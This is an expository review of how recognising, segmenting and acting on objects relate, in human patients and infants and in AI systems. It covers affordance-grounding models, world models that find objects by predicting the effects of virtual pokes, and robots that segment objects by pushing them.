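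Seeing an action can also help people recognize an object that is used in a similar way. Helbig, Steinwender and colleagues (2009), in *Action observation can prime visual object recognition*, showed people an action and then a picture of an object, and asked whether a word matched the picture. People were more accurate when the object called for a similar action. Mounoud, Duscherer and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of action perception on object recognition*, found that a mimed action helped children aged 9 to 12 and young adults name the matching tool. However, Campanella and Shallice (2011) found that people working at speed had more trouble telling apart two objects that need similar hand movements than two that only look alike.

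These results suggest that knowing how to handle an object is part of knowing what kind of object it is. They don't show that this knowledge helps people see where the object ends, because each photograph showed a single object and participants only had to identify it.

Amy Needham's 2000 study of infants bears more directly on boundaries. She measured how actively infants of about three to four months explored objects with their hands, mouths and eyes, and tested how they saw a cylinder standing next to a box. Only the more active explorers seemed to see two separate objects. This fits the idea that handling things teaches infants which visible differences mark a boundary. But more mature infants might be better at both tasks, so the correlation does not show that exploring helps infants see boundaries. To test that, experimenters would have to give some infants extra practice at handling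 objects and then compare how they and other infants see boundaries.

Patients with brain damage provide evidence that recognising an object and acting on it are at least partly separate abilities. The best-known case is D.F., whom Melvyn Goodale and David Milner studied after carbon monoxide poisoning had left her unable to recognise shapes. She could not report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it from a distance, but she turned the card correctly when she reached out to post it through the slot. She also could not say which of two blocks was wider, but she opened her finger and thumb by the right amount when she reached for one. Patients with optic ataxia have roughly the opposite problem, recognising objects but reaching for them badly. Goodale and Milner concluded that one visual system serves perception and another guides action.

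D.F. could grasp objects she could not recognise, so grasping an object does not require recognising it. It may still require segmentation, however. Her fingers opened to fit a particular block, so some part of her brain must have had information about where its edges were, even though she could not describe them.

Grasping an object firmly is also different from grasping it to use it. When D.F. picked up everyday tools, she gripped them securely but often in the wrong place for using them. Healthy people can make similar mistakes while doing a second task. *Grasping objects by their handles* (Creem and Proffitt, 2001) found that a task involving word meaning interfered with grasping objects appropriately by their handles, while a visuospatial task did not. So a person seems to need some knowledge of what a spatula is to pick it up by the handle rather than the blade.

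Other patients show the same distinction. People with visual apraxia may be able to name an object in front of them but not show how to use it, even though they can make the right gesture when they hear its name. Some people with semantic dementia, who are losing their knowledge of what things are, still handle familiar objects properly in daily life. The human evidence therefore favours partly separate systems that exchange information over a single ability. Such systems can be functionally integrated without sharing machinery.

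### Finding the part to use

Affordance grounding models take an image and a request, such as "drink" or "open the drawer", and return a mask or heat map of the part to use. This is similar to ordinary segmentation, but the prompt is an action, and the model has to work out which part is used for it.

Zhang and Yeh (2026), in *Zero-shot 2D Grounding with Novel Affordance Types*, describe a method called AffordAnything that assembles such a model from existing networks. Given a picture of a breakfast table and the word "drink", it works as follows:

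1. A detection and segmentation system looks for objects associated with "drink" and returns a mask for each, perhaps the mug and a glass.
2. A program divides each mask into smaller patches, some spread evenly over the object and some along its border.
3. The image–text network CLIP turns each patch into a feature vector fₖ and the word into a vector t.
4. The method weights each patch by its similarity to the word and adds up the weighted patches to make a local map.
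5. It then combines this with a global map, which compares the word with the whole image.

The calculation for a single object is:

wₖ = exp(cos(fₖ, t)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(fⱼ, t))

Local map = Σₖ wₖMₖ

Final map = α × global map + (1 − α) × local map

Here Mₖ is the mask of patch k, cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and α sets the balance between the maps. Suppose the mug has just two patches, the rim and the base, with similarities to "drink" of 0.30 and 0.20. Their weights are then about 0.52 and 0.48, so the formula only slightly favours the rim. A trained version, AffordAnything+, learns a correction to each similarity and a suitable α for each image and request.

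Zhang and Yeh tested whether such models can handle affordances they had no training masks for. Earlier tests had mostly used new kinds of object with familiar actions. Here, a model might train on where to hold a knife and then have to find the part that cuts. The table gives IoU at a threshold of 0.4, multiplied by 100, on two datasets. All the models except the untrained version of AffordAnything had a little training on the other affordances.

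| Model | AGD20K-NAT | UMD-NAT |
|---|---|---|
| OOAL, an affordance specialist | 10.6 | 18.3 |
| Best of four general segmentation models | 13.7 | 26.9 |
| AffordAnything, untrained | 21.3 | 27.9 |
| AffordAnything+ | 22.9 | 30.3 |

The specialist, OOAL, did worse than the best general segmentation model on both datasets. Zhang and Yeh attribute this to OOAL's learned text prompts, which fit the actions in its training set too closely. But the size of the gap depends on which actions the experimenters hold out of training. On two other splits of AGD20K, OOAL scored 20.4 and 14.0, while AffordAnything+ scored 29.5 and 29.3.

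Much of AffordAnything's success comes from finding the right object. On the validation images, the detection and segmentation system scored 17.9 by itself, compared with 20.5 for the full untrained method. The actions were new only in the sense that the models had no masks showing where they take place. CLIP had already learned from a huge number of captioned pictures, and many of the captions presumably mentioned cutting and drinking.

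### Requests that name a goal

People often say what they want without naming an action or an object. *Can Segmentation Models Understand the World?* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone saying "I want to drink water" in front of a mug, a kettle and a plate. Before it receives the request, the paper's system, SegWorld, describes the scene, including which objects are present and what might happen with them. Given the request, it then writes out a chain from the goal to an object, an action, a part and that part's affordance. A final token from this chain prompts SAM 2's mask decoder.

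On 232 test examples whose images did not appear in training, SegWorld averaged an IoU of 0.612, compared with 0.480 for Affordance-R1, the best alternative. The written reasoning seems to contribute a good deal, since the score fell to 0.438 without the initial description of the scene and to 0.402 without the chain from object to affordance. SegWorld had also trained on requests of this kind, but a version without that training still scored 0.514.

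The benchmark counts only one part as correct for each goal, which is a serious limitation when several parts would work. A suitcase, for example, can be carried by its top handle or its side handle. This may help explain why, on the larger test set, SegWorld scored 0.253 for holding but 0.775 for sitting, since there are usually more ways to hold an object than to sit on one.

The object an agent needs to act on can also be some distance from the one it wants to affect. To turn on a ceiling light, for example, an agent has to find the wall switch. *UniFunc3D* (Lin and Xu, 2026) criticises an earlier method for using a text-only language model to choose the target before any model had processed visual input from the room. When asked to plug a device into a socket behind an armchair, that method could select the device instead of the socket. UniFunc3D uses one model to interpret the request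 while searching video of the room, and then to check the resulting masks. Its average IoU was 59.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods that needed no special training. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of joining the steps, because UniFunc3D also used newer language and segmentation models.

### Predicting what happens after contact

A mask on a drawer handle doesn't show whether to pull, lift or turn it. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AFUN*, present a model that predicts the object's path after contact as well as the part to touch. Its input is a colour image with depth measurements and a short description of the task. The path is a Bézier curve, a smooth curve that a few control points define:

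B(t) = Σₖ C(K, k) (1 − t)ᴷ⁻ᵏ tᵏ Pₖ

Here t runs from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at the end, K is the number of control points after the starting one, and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from K. The starting point P₀ is the centre of the masked surface, and the network predicts the other control points. If K is 1, the formula reduces to (1 − t)P₀ + tP₁, a straight line, which would suit a drawer. More control points allow a curved path, such as the one the handle of a microwave door follows as it opens.

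To train AFUN, the team started with 1.24 million short clips of people and robots handling objects, in real scenes and simulations. They tracked the object's movement rather than the hand's, because the hand's path also includes the approach, which doesn't show how a drawer moves. After automatic filtering and manual checks, 59,867 examples remained.

AFUN's masks had an average IoU of 69.3 out of 100 over eight test sets, compared with 45.4 for the best alternative. Its paths were also better than those of earlier methods, but not very precise. The predicted end point was off by an average of 14 cm on the team's own test set, and by 32 cm and 44 cm on two others; 44 cm is about how far many kitchen drawers open.

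A real robot using these predictions nevertheless succeeded in every attempt to pick up a screwdriver or take the lid off a pot, and in 80% of attempts to open a drawer or a microwave. AFUN predicted where to act and how the object should move, but a separate program, AnyGrasp, chose the grasps by finding feasible gripper positions from a three-dimensional scan of the scene.

### When there is nothing to mark

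Most actions involve more than one object, each with a different role. *EgoAfford* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a model to produce three masks: one for the object acted on, one for any tool in the hand and one for the destination. When someone pours water from a kettle into a cup, the object mask should cover the spout and the destination mask should cover the cup. The tool mask should be empty, because the person holds the kettle directly.

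Existing specialist models hardly ever left a mask empty when they should have. The 2,215 real test images included 2,768 cases in which the action had no such object, so the mask should have been empty. AffordanceVLM correctly returned nothing in 3 of them (0.1%), AFUN in 31 (1.1%) and Affordance-R1 in 121 (4.4%). If asked which tool someone is using to pick up a cup with bare hands, these models will almost always mark something. This is probably a result of their earlier training, since an affordance dataset normally pairs each request with a part to find.

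Further training largely corrected this. The team trained seven models on about 40,000 examples, a third of them with synthetic images. All seven scored above 97 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects. The best, Sa2VA, reached 61.1% on overall mask accuracy, which is the total overlap across the test set divided by the total area covered. Without training on the dataset, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 59.8% when it chose points and boxes for SAM 2 to turn into masks. Zhang and Yeh had found that GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, could not reliably locate usable parts. General-purpose models therefore seem to be improving quickly at this, though the two tests differ.

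An empty mask in this dataset means that an action uses no tool or has no destination, not that the action is impossible. The real images come from videos in which somebody went on to do what the instruction describes, so the action was always possible. A model could learn that picking up a cup needs no tool and still mark the handle of a cup glued to the table.

In one test, Guan and colleagues swapped instructions between images, which would often produce impossible requests. Sa2VA's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 7.1%, which shows that its masks depend heavily on the instruction. But this score compared the new masks with the correct answers for the old instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the model returned nothing because the scene had nothing suitable in it.

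Masks of this kind can help a machine act. Guan and colleagues used two versions of GPT-6 to control a two-armed robot in three tasks, such as putting a cabbage in a container and closing the lid. The weaker version, Luna, completed 14 of 30 trials with masks drawn on a reference image and 5 of 30 without them. The stronger version, Astra, improved only from 21 to 22, perhaps because it could already find the right parts without masks. In simulation, masks increased the number of steps a smaller control model got right from 41 to 45 out of 51, too small a difference to be sure of.

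### Whether a mask is an affordance

Each of these systems takes as input an image of the object and a request for an action or a goal, but no information about the agent. Zhang and Yeh define their task as finding the part of an object that a human can interact with, so information about the human body comes only from the people who made the labels. Assuming a human agent is reasonable for software that advises people, but it can give the wrong answer for a robot. For instance, they observe that grasping a bottle involves its central body. This is true for an adult hand, but a gripper that opens to 4 cm would have to hold most wine bottles by the neck.

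Force is missing as well. A gripper that pinches a mug's handle from both sides holds it up by friction, and to keep it from slipping the gripper needs:

2μN ≥ mg

Here N is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the friction coefficient, m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the mug weighs 400 grams and μ is 0.4, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. Adding 300 grams of coffee raises this to 8.6 newtons. A gripper that can press with only 6 newtons can therefore lift the empty mug but not the full one. The two mugs look identical from the side, so a model that sees only that view must return the same mask for both, and it will be wrong about whether this gripper can lift one of them.

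A defender of these models could say that this asks too much of one component. People also misjudge the weight of a closed milk carton and correct their grip as they lift it. A robot can use a mask to choose where to try, while other components check the width of the gripper and adjust the force. AFUN and AnyGrasp already divide the work this way and together cover more of the relation than either does alone. If Chen and colleagues are right that several models can form a distributed system, the combination might represent affordances even though its mask does not.

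By itself, though, a mask labelled "graspable" is better described as a guess about where people usually take hold. To test whether a model represents more than that, experimenters could keep the picture and the action the same and change the gripper. As the gripper's maximum opening shrinks from 10 cm to 4 cm, the mask should move from the body of the bottle to its neck. If the gripper can't open wide enough for the neck, the mask should be empty. Users can already describe the gripper in a text request to any of these models, but none of the benchmarks includes such a test.

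## Finding objects by predicting the effects of imagined pushes

Someone who can't tell whether a lid is attached to a mug can nudge the lid and see whether the mug moves too. Some world models let a program run a similar test on a still photograph. The program imposes a small motion, called a virtual poke, on one point of the picture, and the model predicts how everything else will move. Whatever is predicted to move with the poked point counts as part of the same object.

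This turns the Spelke object into something a program can compute. A model can predict whether the logo on a mug would move without the mug, so an annotator doesn't have to decide whether the logo counts as a separate object.

Daniel Bear, the first author of *Physion*, and others introduced an early version of this method in 2023. They called it a counterfactual world model because it predicts what would happen if something in the scene were different. The network receives one complete video frame and a few patches of the next, and fills in the rest. To simulate pushing a mug, a program copies a patch of the mug to a slightly different place in the otherwise empty second frame. If the network predicts that the whole mug shifts, comparing the two frames shows how far the mug extends.

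The weakness of this version is that the network makes only one prediction, an average of the outcomes it has learned to expect. If someone's hand moves, the rest of the body may stay still or move with it. The average of those two pictures is a blur, so a program can't tell where the moving object ends.

### How SpelkeNet turns a poke into a mask

*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single answer with a range of possible answers. Its model, SpelkeNet, predicts optical flow, a map of arrows that show how far and in what direction each patch of an image moves between two frames. If a mug slides ten pixels to the right across a table, the arrows on the mug are ten pixels long and point right, and the arrows on the table have zero length.

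SpelkeNet has 7 billion parameters and works like a language model, except that its tokens stand for image patches and flow arrows instead of pieces of words. From a picture and any arrows already in place, it predicts a probability for each possible arrow at any other location. It learned this from about 7,000 hours of video without any object outlines. Labels did help indirectly, because its flow data came from SEA-RAFT, a network trained on examples with the correct motion marked.

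To find an object, a program uses SpelkeNet as follows:

1. It adds a token for a motionless camera. Otherwise the model could treat the poke as a sign that the camera had moved, and predict that the whole picture would shift.
2. It maps how likely each location is to move, and picks a point with a high value.
3. It imposes a short arrow on that point, the virtual poke, and calculates the expected arrow everywhere else.
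4. It repeats this with pokes in several directions and calculates how well each location follows them on average.
5. It sets a threshold and keeps the locations that score above it. These form the mask.

The formulas for steps 2 to 4 are:

m(u) = Σ Pᵤ(v), over all arrows v longer than τ

Eᵣ(u) = Σ Pᵤ(v | fᵣ) v, over all arrows v

A(u) = (1/R) Σᵣ fᵣ · Eᵣ(u)

Pᵤ(v) is the probability of arrow v at location u, and τ is the shortest movement that counts. The r-th of R pokes is fᵣ, and Eᵣ(u) is the average arrow at u after that poke, weighted by probability. The dot in the last line means the dot product of two arrows, which is positive if they point in roughly the same direction, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in roughly opposite directions.

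Suppose the program pokes the body of a mug four times, one unit each to the right, left, up and down. The model predicts that the handle will move 0.9 units in the direction of each poke and that the tabletop will stay still. It also predicts that a ball next to the mug will drift 0.3 units to the right every time, perhaps because it looks like it is already rolling. The table shows the dot products.

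| Poke | Handle | Table | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Left | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Up | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

After the first poke alone, the ball seems to follow the mug a little. But the ball still drifts to the right after the poke to the left, which cancels out the apparent link. Venkatesh and colleagues find that SpelkeNet often predicts such stray motion in other objects, and that averaging over several pokes suppresses it.

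The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups so that the scores within each group are as similar as possible. Here it would put the handle in one group and the table and ball in the other. A saucer would be harder to place if it scored 0.4 because the model predicted that the mug would sometimes drag it along. Otsu's method would still put the saucer in one of the groups, and which one would depend partly on the other scores in the picture.

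If a program samples the arrow for each location independently, an object with moving parts may move inconsistently, with a person's upper arm going one way and the forearm another. SpelkeNet can instead fill in the arrows one at a time, basing each on those already placed, and the program can average several complete results. If a poke to someone's hand moves the whole body in one result out of four, the torso scores about a quarter as much as the hand.

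A program can also look for every object in a picture without a person choosing a point. It pokes many likely points and records how each location responds to all the pokes. It then groups the locations with similar responses, starting with the point whose motion is most strongly linked to the rest of the picture.

### What counts as the right answer

To test SpelkeNet, Venkatesh and colleagues created SpelkeBench from about 500 photographs with existing outlines drawn by annotators and about 50 images from robot recordings. They removed the outlines of sky, ground and other background, then those of objects that don't normally move, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They then chose pictures in which every remaining outline fitted the definition of a Spelke object.

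In the main test, each model received one point on each object. The program poked that point in eight directions and sampled three results per direction. In a second test, the models had to find all the objects without any points. The table compares SpelkeNet with SAM 2. Recall is the share of true objects that a model finds, precision is the share of its masks that match a true object, and F1 combines the two.

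| Test | Measure | SAM 2 | SpelkeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a point | Mean IoU | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| With a point | Recall | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Without a point | Mean IoU | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Without a point | Recall | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Without a point | Precision | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Without a point | F1 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

SAM 2's mean IoU was higher without a point prompt than with one. Without a point, it returns many masks, including logos, parts and whole objects, and the scoring matches each true object to a mask that fits it well. SAM 2 therefore often outlines the movable object well, but a single point doesn't reliably select that outline. Its precision is low because most of its masks are of things that the benchmark doesn't count as objects.

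SpelkeNet was only slightly better than two other methods that learn without outlines, ProMerge and CutLER, which had F1 scores of 0.36 and 0.34. The older counterfactual world model had a mean IoU of 0.48 when prompted with a point, well below SAM 2's score, and it often merged neighbouring objects.

SpelkeBench favours SpelkeNet because the benchmark is built around the model's definition of an object. SAM 2 loses marks for outlining a logo or a kitchen sink, even if the outline is perfect. The benchmark also relies on people's judgments of what would move, since nobody pushed the objects in the photographs. The results show that SpelkeNet's masks fit this definition better than SAM 2's when both start from a click, but they can't show that the definition is useful.

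An image-editing test provides better evidence of that. 3DEditBench has 100 real images, each with a point on an object, an instruction to move or rotate it, and an image of the correct result. Venkatesh and colleagues gave four editing programs masks from either SAM or SpelkeNet and kept everything else the same. The table gives the IoU between the object in the edited image and the object in the correct image.

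| Editing program | SAM masks | SpelkeNet masks |
|---|---|---|
| LRAS-3D | 0.633 | 0.776 |
| LightningDrag | 0.536 | 0.679 |
| DiffusionHandles | 0.495 | 0.576 |
| Diffusion as Shader | 0.503 | 0.640 |

All four editing programs did better with SpelkeNet's masks than with SAM's, by 0.08 to 0.14. SAM's masks often covered only part of an object, so the program moved that part and left the rest behind. The comparison is fair for moving objects, although the group that developed SpelkeNet also introduced the editing benchmark. It doesn't show that SpelkeNet's masks would be better for other purposes, such as recolouring a logo.

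The definition is less clear-cut than a benchmark with one correct mask per object suggests. When a program pokes the bottom object in a stack, SpelkeNet's mask includes everything the object supports. Poking a saucer should therefore select the saucer and the mug on it, while poking the mug might select only the mug. Both masks would be right about what moves, but they overlap, so they don't divide the scene into separate objects. Venkatesh and colleagues run into this problem when they describe a robot clearing a table. They want it to treat a plate and its contents as one unit but a napkin resting on the plate as an independent object, although the napkin would normally move with the plate too.

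### One predictor trained on children's video

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) uses imagined changes to get several kinds of information from one network. The Zero-shot World Model learned from 868 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by 34 young children. "Zero-shot" here means that the network was not trained on the test tasks or shown examples of them.

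The training resembles that of the older counterfactual world models. The network receives one full frame and 10% of the patches of a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly add information about how things have moved. A program can then change the input slightly and compare the network's predictions with and without the change.

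| To find | The program changes | Then it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | A point in the first frame, by adding a white dot | Where the dot appears in the predicted second frame |
| Relative depth | A point in the left-eye view, by adding a white dot | How far the dot shifts in the right-eye view (nearer points shift more) |
| An object's mask | A patch of the object, by moving it in eight directions | Which other pixels move with the patch |
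| A physical outcome | The second frame, by revealing where a hand has moved | Whether the prediction is closer to the true outcome than to the starting picture |

The depth measurement and the mask both build on optical flow. The mask comes from the flow between the original picture and the imagined one. The program keeps the corners of the picture unchanged to signal that the camera is still.

When given only two frames, the version trained on children's video tracked points about as accurately as specialist networks trained on labels. It was also 94% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. On SpelkeBench, it had a mean IoU of 0.50, about the same as the best of several Mask2Former segmentation models trained on labels (0.51) but below SAM 2 (0.62). A larger version trained on about 7,000 hours of more varied video scored 0.61. A version trained on only 132 hours of video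 from a single child did about as well on most tasks as the one trained on the full set of children's video.

The physics test consists of 100 pairs of pictures of a hand with one or two objects. It covers whether an object moves as a whole, what happens to stacked objects when one moves, and whether a push passes from one object to another. The version trained on children's video scored close to 100% in almost every category. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true outcome than to the starting picture. A model can therefore pass when it predicts that a block moves in the right direction but not far enough.

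The test doesn't cover object permanence, which would require the model to retain information from more than two frames. The model can predict that a mug will move with the saucer under it, but there is no evidence that it would represent the mug as still existing behind a cereal box. The test also doesn't measure sensitivity to mass, because the hand moves the objects whatever they weigh. Aw and colleagues made only a preliminary check of mass sensitivity.

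These results cast some doubt on the idea that children's video contains too little information for learning physics. A V-JEPA 2 model trained on the same 868 hours scored lower on the physics test. Some of the earlier failures with children's video may therefore be due to the kind of model, although those failures were on IntPhys 2, which also requires remembering hidden objects.

V-JEPA 2 with its usual training data also came close to 100% in most physics categories, but its masks on SpelkeBench scored only 0.25 to 0.31. Those masks came from grouping patches with similar features, which is a poor test of what a model can separate. When the experimenters grouped the Zero-shot World Model's features in the same way, its score fell from 0.50 to 0.42. They warn that low scores of this kind don't show that a model lacks the information. V-JEPA 2's result could mean that a model can predict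 simple physical events without separating objects well, but the grouping method may also have lowered its score.

### Feeding predicted motion back into the model

In both SpelkeNet and the Zero-shot World Model, the masks are a final product. The predictor doesn't use them to make better predictions. Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, propose a cycle that would return such information to the model:

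1. Train a network to predict missing patches of video.
2. Use imagined changes to extract flow, depth or object masks from it.
3. Convert these into new tokens, mix them with the video tokens and continue training.

The same network can then predict the new tokens or take them as input. For example, it can first predict the flow in a scene and then generate a next frame that matches it.

So far, Kotar and colleagues have completed the cycle only for optical flow. On SpelkeBench, adding flow raised the network's mean IoU from 0.58 to 0.65. They label this as a test without points, but their scores for SAM and DINOv2 match those Venkatesh and colleagues report for the test with points, so they probably ran that test, which is easier. Part of the improvement comes from keeping shadows out of the masks. If a program pokes a mug by copying a patch of the picture, the network often moves the mug's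 shadow as well, and the shadow ends up in the mask. A flow arrow specifies the mug's motion without changing the picture, which makes the mug easier to separate from its shadow.

Flow also improved video prediction. Without it, the network often predicted that a walking person or a galloping horse would stay still, because no motion was a safe guess when many movements were possible. Predicting the flow first commits the network to one movement. On a measure of the difference between predicted and real video, the error fell from 223 to 198 on one dataset and from 307 to 173 on another. Some of this gain may come from extra training, since the version with flow trained on another 0.5 trillion tokens.

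This is closer to functional integration than a one-way chain, because something extracted from the model's predictions goes back into the model and improves later predictions. But the experiment fed back motion rather than objects, so it doesn't show whether a model predicts better once it has explicit masks.

Kotar and colleagues also have the model represent uncertainty about the boundary between a teacup and its saucer. In one sampled future the two move together, and in another only the cup moves. A program can use these samples to work out the order in which to unstack objects. It simulates poking each object in turn and estimates the probability that the other will move. If poking the saucer moves the cup in 90% of samples, but poking the cup moves the saucer in 20%, the cup should come off first.

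### Asking a video generator for masks

A general video generator may do some of this without any special procedure. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, Google's 2025 generator. They gave it a photograph and a written request for an animation that covers each object in a different flat colour. A program then converted the colours into masks.

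Veo 3 reached a mean IoU of 0.74 on 50 photographs, each with one to three large objects, which was below SAM 2's score on the same photographs. The 0.74 uses the best frame from ten attempts, and a user could not identify that frame without already having the correct segmentation. Asking for a white background instead of a green one lowered the score to 0.66. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that this is because green screens are common in video.

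They also attempted each of 62 tasks twelve times and judged the results themselves. The table shows some of the tasks that involve objects.

| Task | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Colour each object in a photograph | 33% |
| Show a rock sinking when a hand lets go of it | 83% |
| Show a bottle cap floating when a hand lets go of it | 58% |
| Remove at least three objects from a scene, one at a time | 50% |
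| Show robot hands picking up a hammer as a person would | 50% |

Wiedemer and colleagues describe these abilities as a hierarchy in which modelling the world builds on perceiving it, and manipulating it builds on both. Their experiments don't test this, because they make a separate request for each task. The generator could colour a hammer correctly and then draw a hand gripping it without relying on the first ability to do the second task. The system also includes a language model that rewrites each request before the generator receives it, and this model could have added that people hold a hammer by the handle.

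*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) found that Veo 3 could show a plausible way of handling a clearly specified object. When the task required planning a movement, it sometimes took a shortcut. In one video, it created a new cucumber instead of moving the original. Putting these abilities in one network evidently doesn't ensure that it uses the same object from start to finish.

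### Whether prediction can come first

The argument from solidity starts with an observer who picks out objects and then applies a physical principle to them. SpelkeNet and the Zero-shot World Model work in the opposite order. Engineers train a network to predict motion without giving it any segmentation masks, and then use its predictions to find the objects, so these networks don't need segmentation as an input.

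These results count against the idea that segmentation has to be finished, or even explicit, before prediction can begin. They don't refute the weaker conceptual claim, which requires only some notion of a segmented surface. A network that predicts the handle will move with the mug while the table stays still has in effect distinguished the mug from the table, even if it has no separate code for either, and this may be enough.

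Pokes are also better evidence of how a network itself groups things than classifiers trained on its features. A classifier may find information that the network never uses, as with the ball in the closed box. A poke tests the network's predictions directly, so if the network predicts that the handle will move with the mug, whatever information links them must affect that prediction. However, the network could be relying on many small links between neighbouring patches, without representing the mug as a whole.

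Aw and colleagues tested their model repeatedly during training and found that its physics score had made 80% of its eventual improvement after 8.7% of the training, while its segmentation score (IoU) took until 69.8%. They caution against concluding that prediction develops before segmentation, because the tests differ in difficulty. The physics test only requires a prediction to be on the right side of a line, whereas IoU continues to rise as the edges of a mask become sharper. The model might have had a rough notion of the object as early as it learned the physics.

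The models support Spelke's suggestion that infants could learn to find still objects by watching moving ones. SpelkeNet learns from video of moving scenes and can then find objects in a still photograph. This shows that a network can learn this way, but not that infants do.

Aw and colleagues also argue that their results challenge the view that babies need extensive innate knowledge of objects. They suggest that evolution might provide the learning method and a few simple procedures for extracting what the network has learned, while experience provides the rest. A nativist could reply that one of these procedures already contains an important idea about objects. The network learns which things move together, but engineers wrote the rule that such things count as one object. If evolution gave babies the same rule, they would start life with something very close to one of Spelke's principles.

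### Why "likely to move" is not an affordance

Venkatesh and colleagues call their map of likely movement a "motion affordance map". Like Kotar and colleagues, they suggest that robots could use it to choose what to handle. In a picture of a table, cups and toys usually score higher than walls and floors, so the map would be a sensible way to narrow the search.

But an affordance depends on an agent and an action as well as an object, and the formula for m(u) includes neither. It gives the probability that a patch will move, given the picture and a still camera. A parked car may score highly because cars often move in videos, although a small robot can't push one. In Kotar and colleagues' examples, a dog's head scores higher than its body. This is a good prediction because dogs turn their heads by themselves, but the head isn't necessarily a good place to take hold.

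The map also leaves out affordances that don't involve moving anything. A floor affords walking and a heavy bench affords sitting, yet both should score low because they normally don't move. A robot that treated every low-scoring region as useless would ignore the surface where it needed to put the mug.

A virtual poke doesn't supply the missing information about the agent, because it specifies a movement and not a force. The program moves a point on the mug by one centimetre, and the model predicts what moves with it. The prediction may be the same whether the mug is empty or full, even though a weak gripper may be able to lift only the empty one. To find out whether the mug is full, the robot would have to try to lift it and measure the resistance.

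## Robots that learn about objects by acting on them

A world model that finds objects by simulating pushes, like the one in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026), is limited by how accurately it predicts their effects. A robot with an arm can instead push a real mug and see what moves. The robot also learns about itself from the push, such as whether its arm can move the mug.

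### How a push separates one object from another

The points on a moving object don't all move by the same amount. If a push makes a mug turn as it slides, the tip of the handle may travel farther than the centre. A program that grouped points by velocity would split the mug in two. What the points on a rigid body share is a single rotation and translation:

p′ = Rp + t

Here p is a point's position before the push, p′ is its position afterwards, R is the rotation and t is the translation. Every point on the body has the same R and t. At any one instant, the rule for velocities is:

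v = u + ω × p

The velocity of the point at p is v, and ω is the rate at which the object turns. The last quantity, u, is the velocity that the object would have at the camera's origin if it extended that far. Suppose a camera looks straight down at a mug that turns anticlockwise at 0.5 radians per second while its centre moves to the right. A spoon slides nearby without turning. On a flat table, ω × (x, y) is (−ωy, ωx), which gives these values:

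| Point | Position (cm) | Velocity (cm/s) | ω | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the mug | (10, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.5 | (2, −5) |
| Tip of the handle | (16, 0) | (2, 3) | 0.5 | (2, −5) |
| Spoon | (20, 0) | (2, 3) | 0 | (2, 3) |

The handle has the same velocity as the spoon and a different velocity from the rest of the mug. Only ω and u show that it belongs to the mug.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *rt-RISeg*, used this rule to build a robot that segments objects by pushing them. A camera on its wrist records colour and depth, and the robot works as follows:

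1. It finds everything that stands above the tabletop and has no mask yet, and divides it into rough clusters.
2. It chooses a two-centimetre push towards the centre of a cluster. It rejects any push that would drive the cluster far into its neighbours, because things that move together look like one object.
3. During the push, it measures how each pixel moves and subtracts the motion that comes from the camera.
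4. It takes many sets of three nearby moving points, calculates ω and u for each set, and groups the sets that have similar values.
5. It extends each group to neighbouring pixels that move in a similar way, which produces a mask.

The robot repeats this until every object has a mask or no suitable push remains. Qian and colleagues tested it on 20 crowded arrangements of toy food and patterned animals. After three to five pushes, it had accurate masks for 75.1% of the objects. The figure was between 45% and 50% for SAM and MSMFormer, two models that segment still images. SAM tended to cut single objects into pieces, and MSMFormer tended to merge separate objects.

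After five pushes, the robot's masks had rough edges, with a boundary score of 51.8 out of 100. Using those masks as prompts for SAM raised the score to 74.9. SAM could trace the edges well once the pushes had shown which object to outline.

The team chose toys whose colours and shapes make them hard to segment, so the advantage would probably be smaller on a table of plain mugs. The method also assumes that objects are rigid, and no single R and t can describe the motion of a crumpling napkin. Unlike a one-way chain, though, this robot has feedback, because its current masks determine where it pushes next and the result of the push changes the masks. Engineers wrote in the rule about rigid bodies, so the robot did not learn the physics it relies on.

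### Early robots that poked and grasped

In the early 2000s, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had a humanoid robot called Cog learn how things roll. *Rock and roll*, a chapter of Fitzpatrick's thesis, describes how Cog poked a toy car, a juice bottle, a ball and a cube about 100 times each. Cog used the sudden motion at contact to find the object's outline, and the outline to find the direction of its long axis. Cog then tracked the object for a dozen frames. It learned that the car tends to roll along its axis and the bottle at right angles to it, while the ball and cube have no preferred direction.

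When someone put one of these objects in front of Cog, the robot chose the poke most likely to make the object roll. It made 15 mistakes in 100 trials, 12 from its imprecise arm and three from misjudging the object's position or angle. Cog could also copy a person who hit the car sideways instead of along its usual rolling direction.

This simple robot combined all three abilities. It segmented an object by moving it, learned how the object behaved and used both to choose an action. But it recognised objects by colour and stored what it had learned about rolling separately for each one, so it would have had to poke an unfamiliar bottle repeatedly to learn how it rolled.

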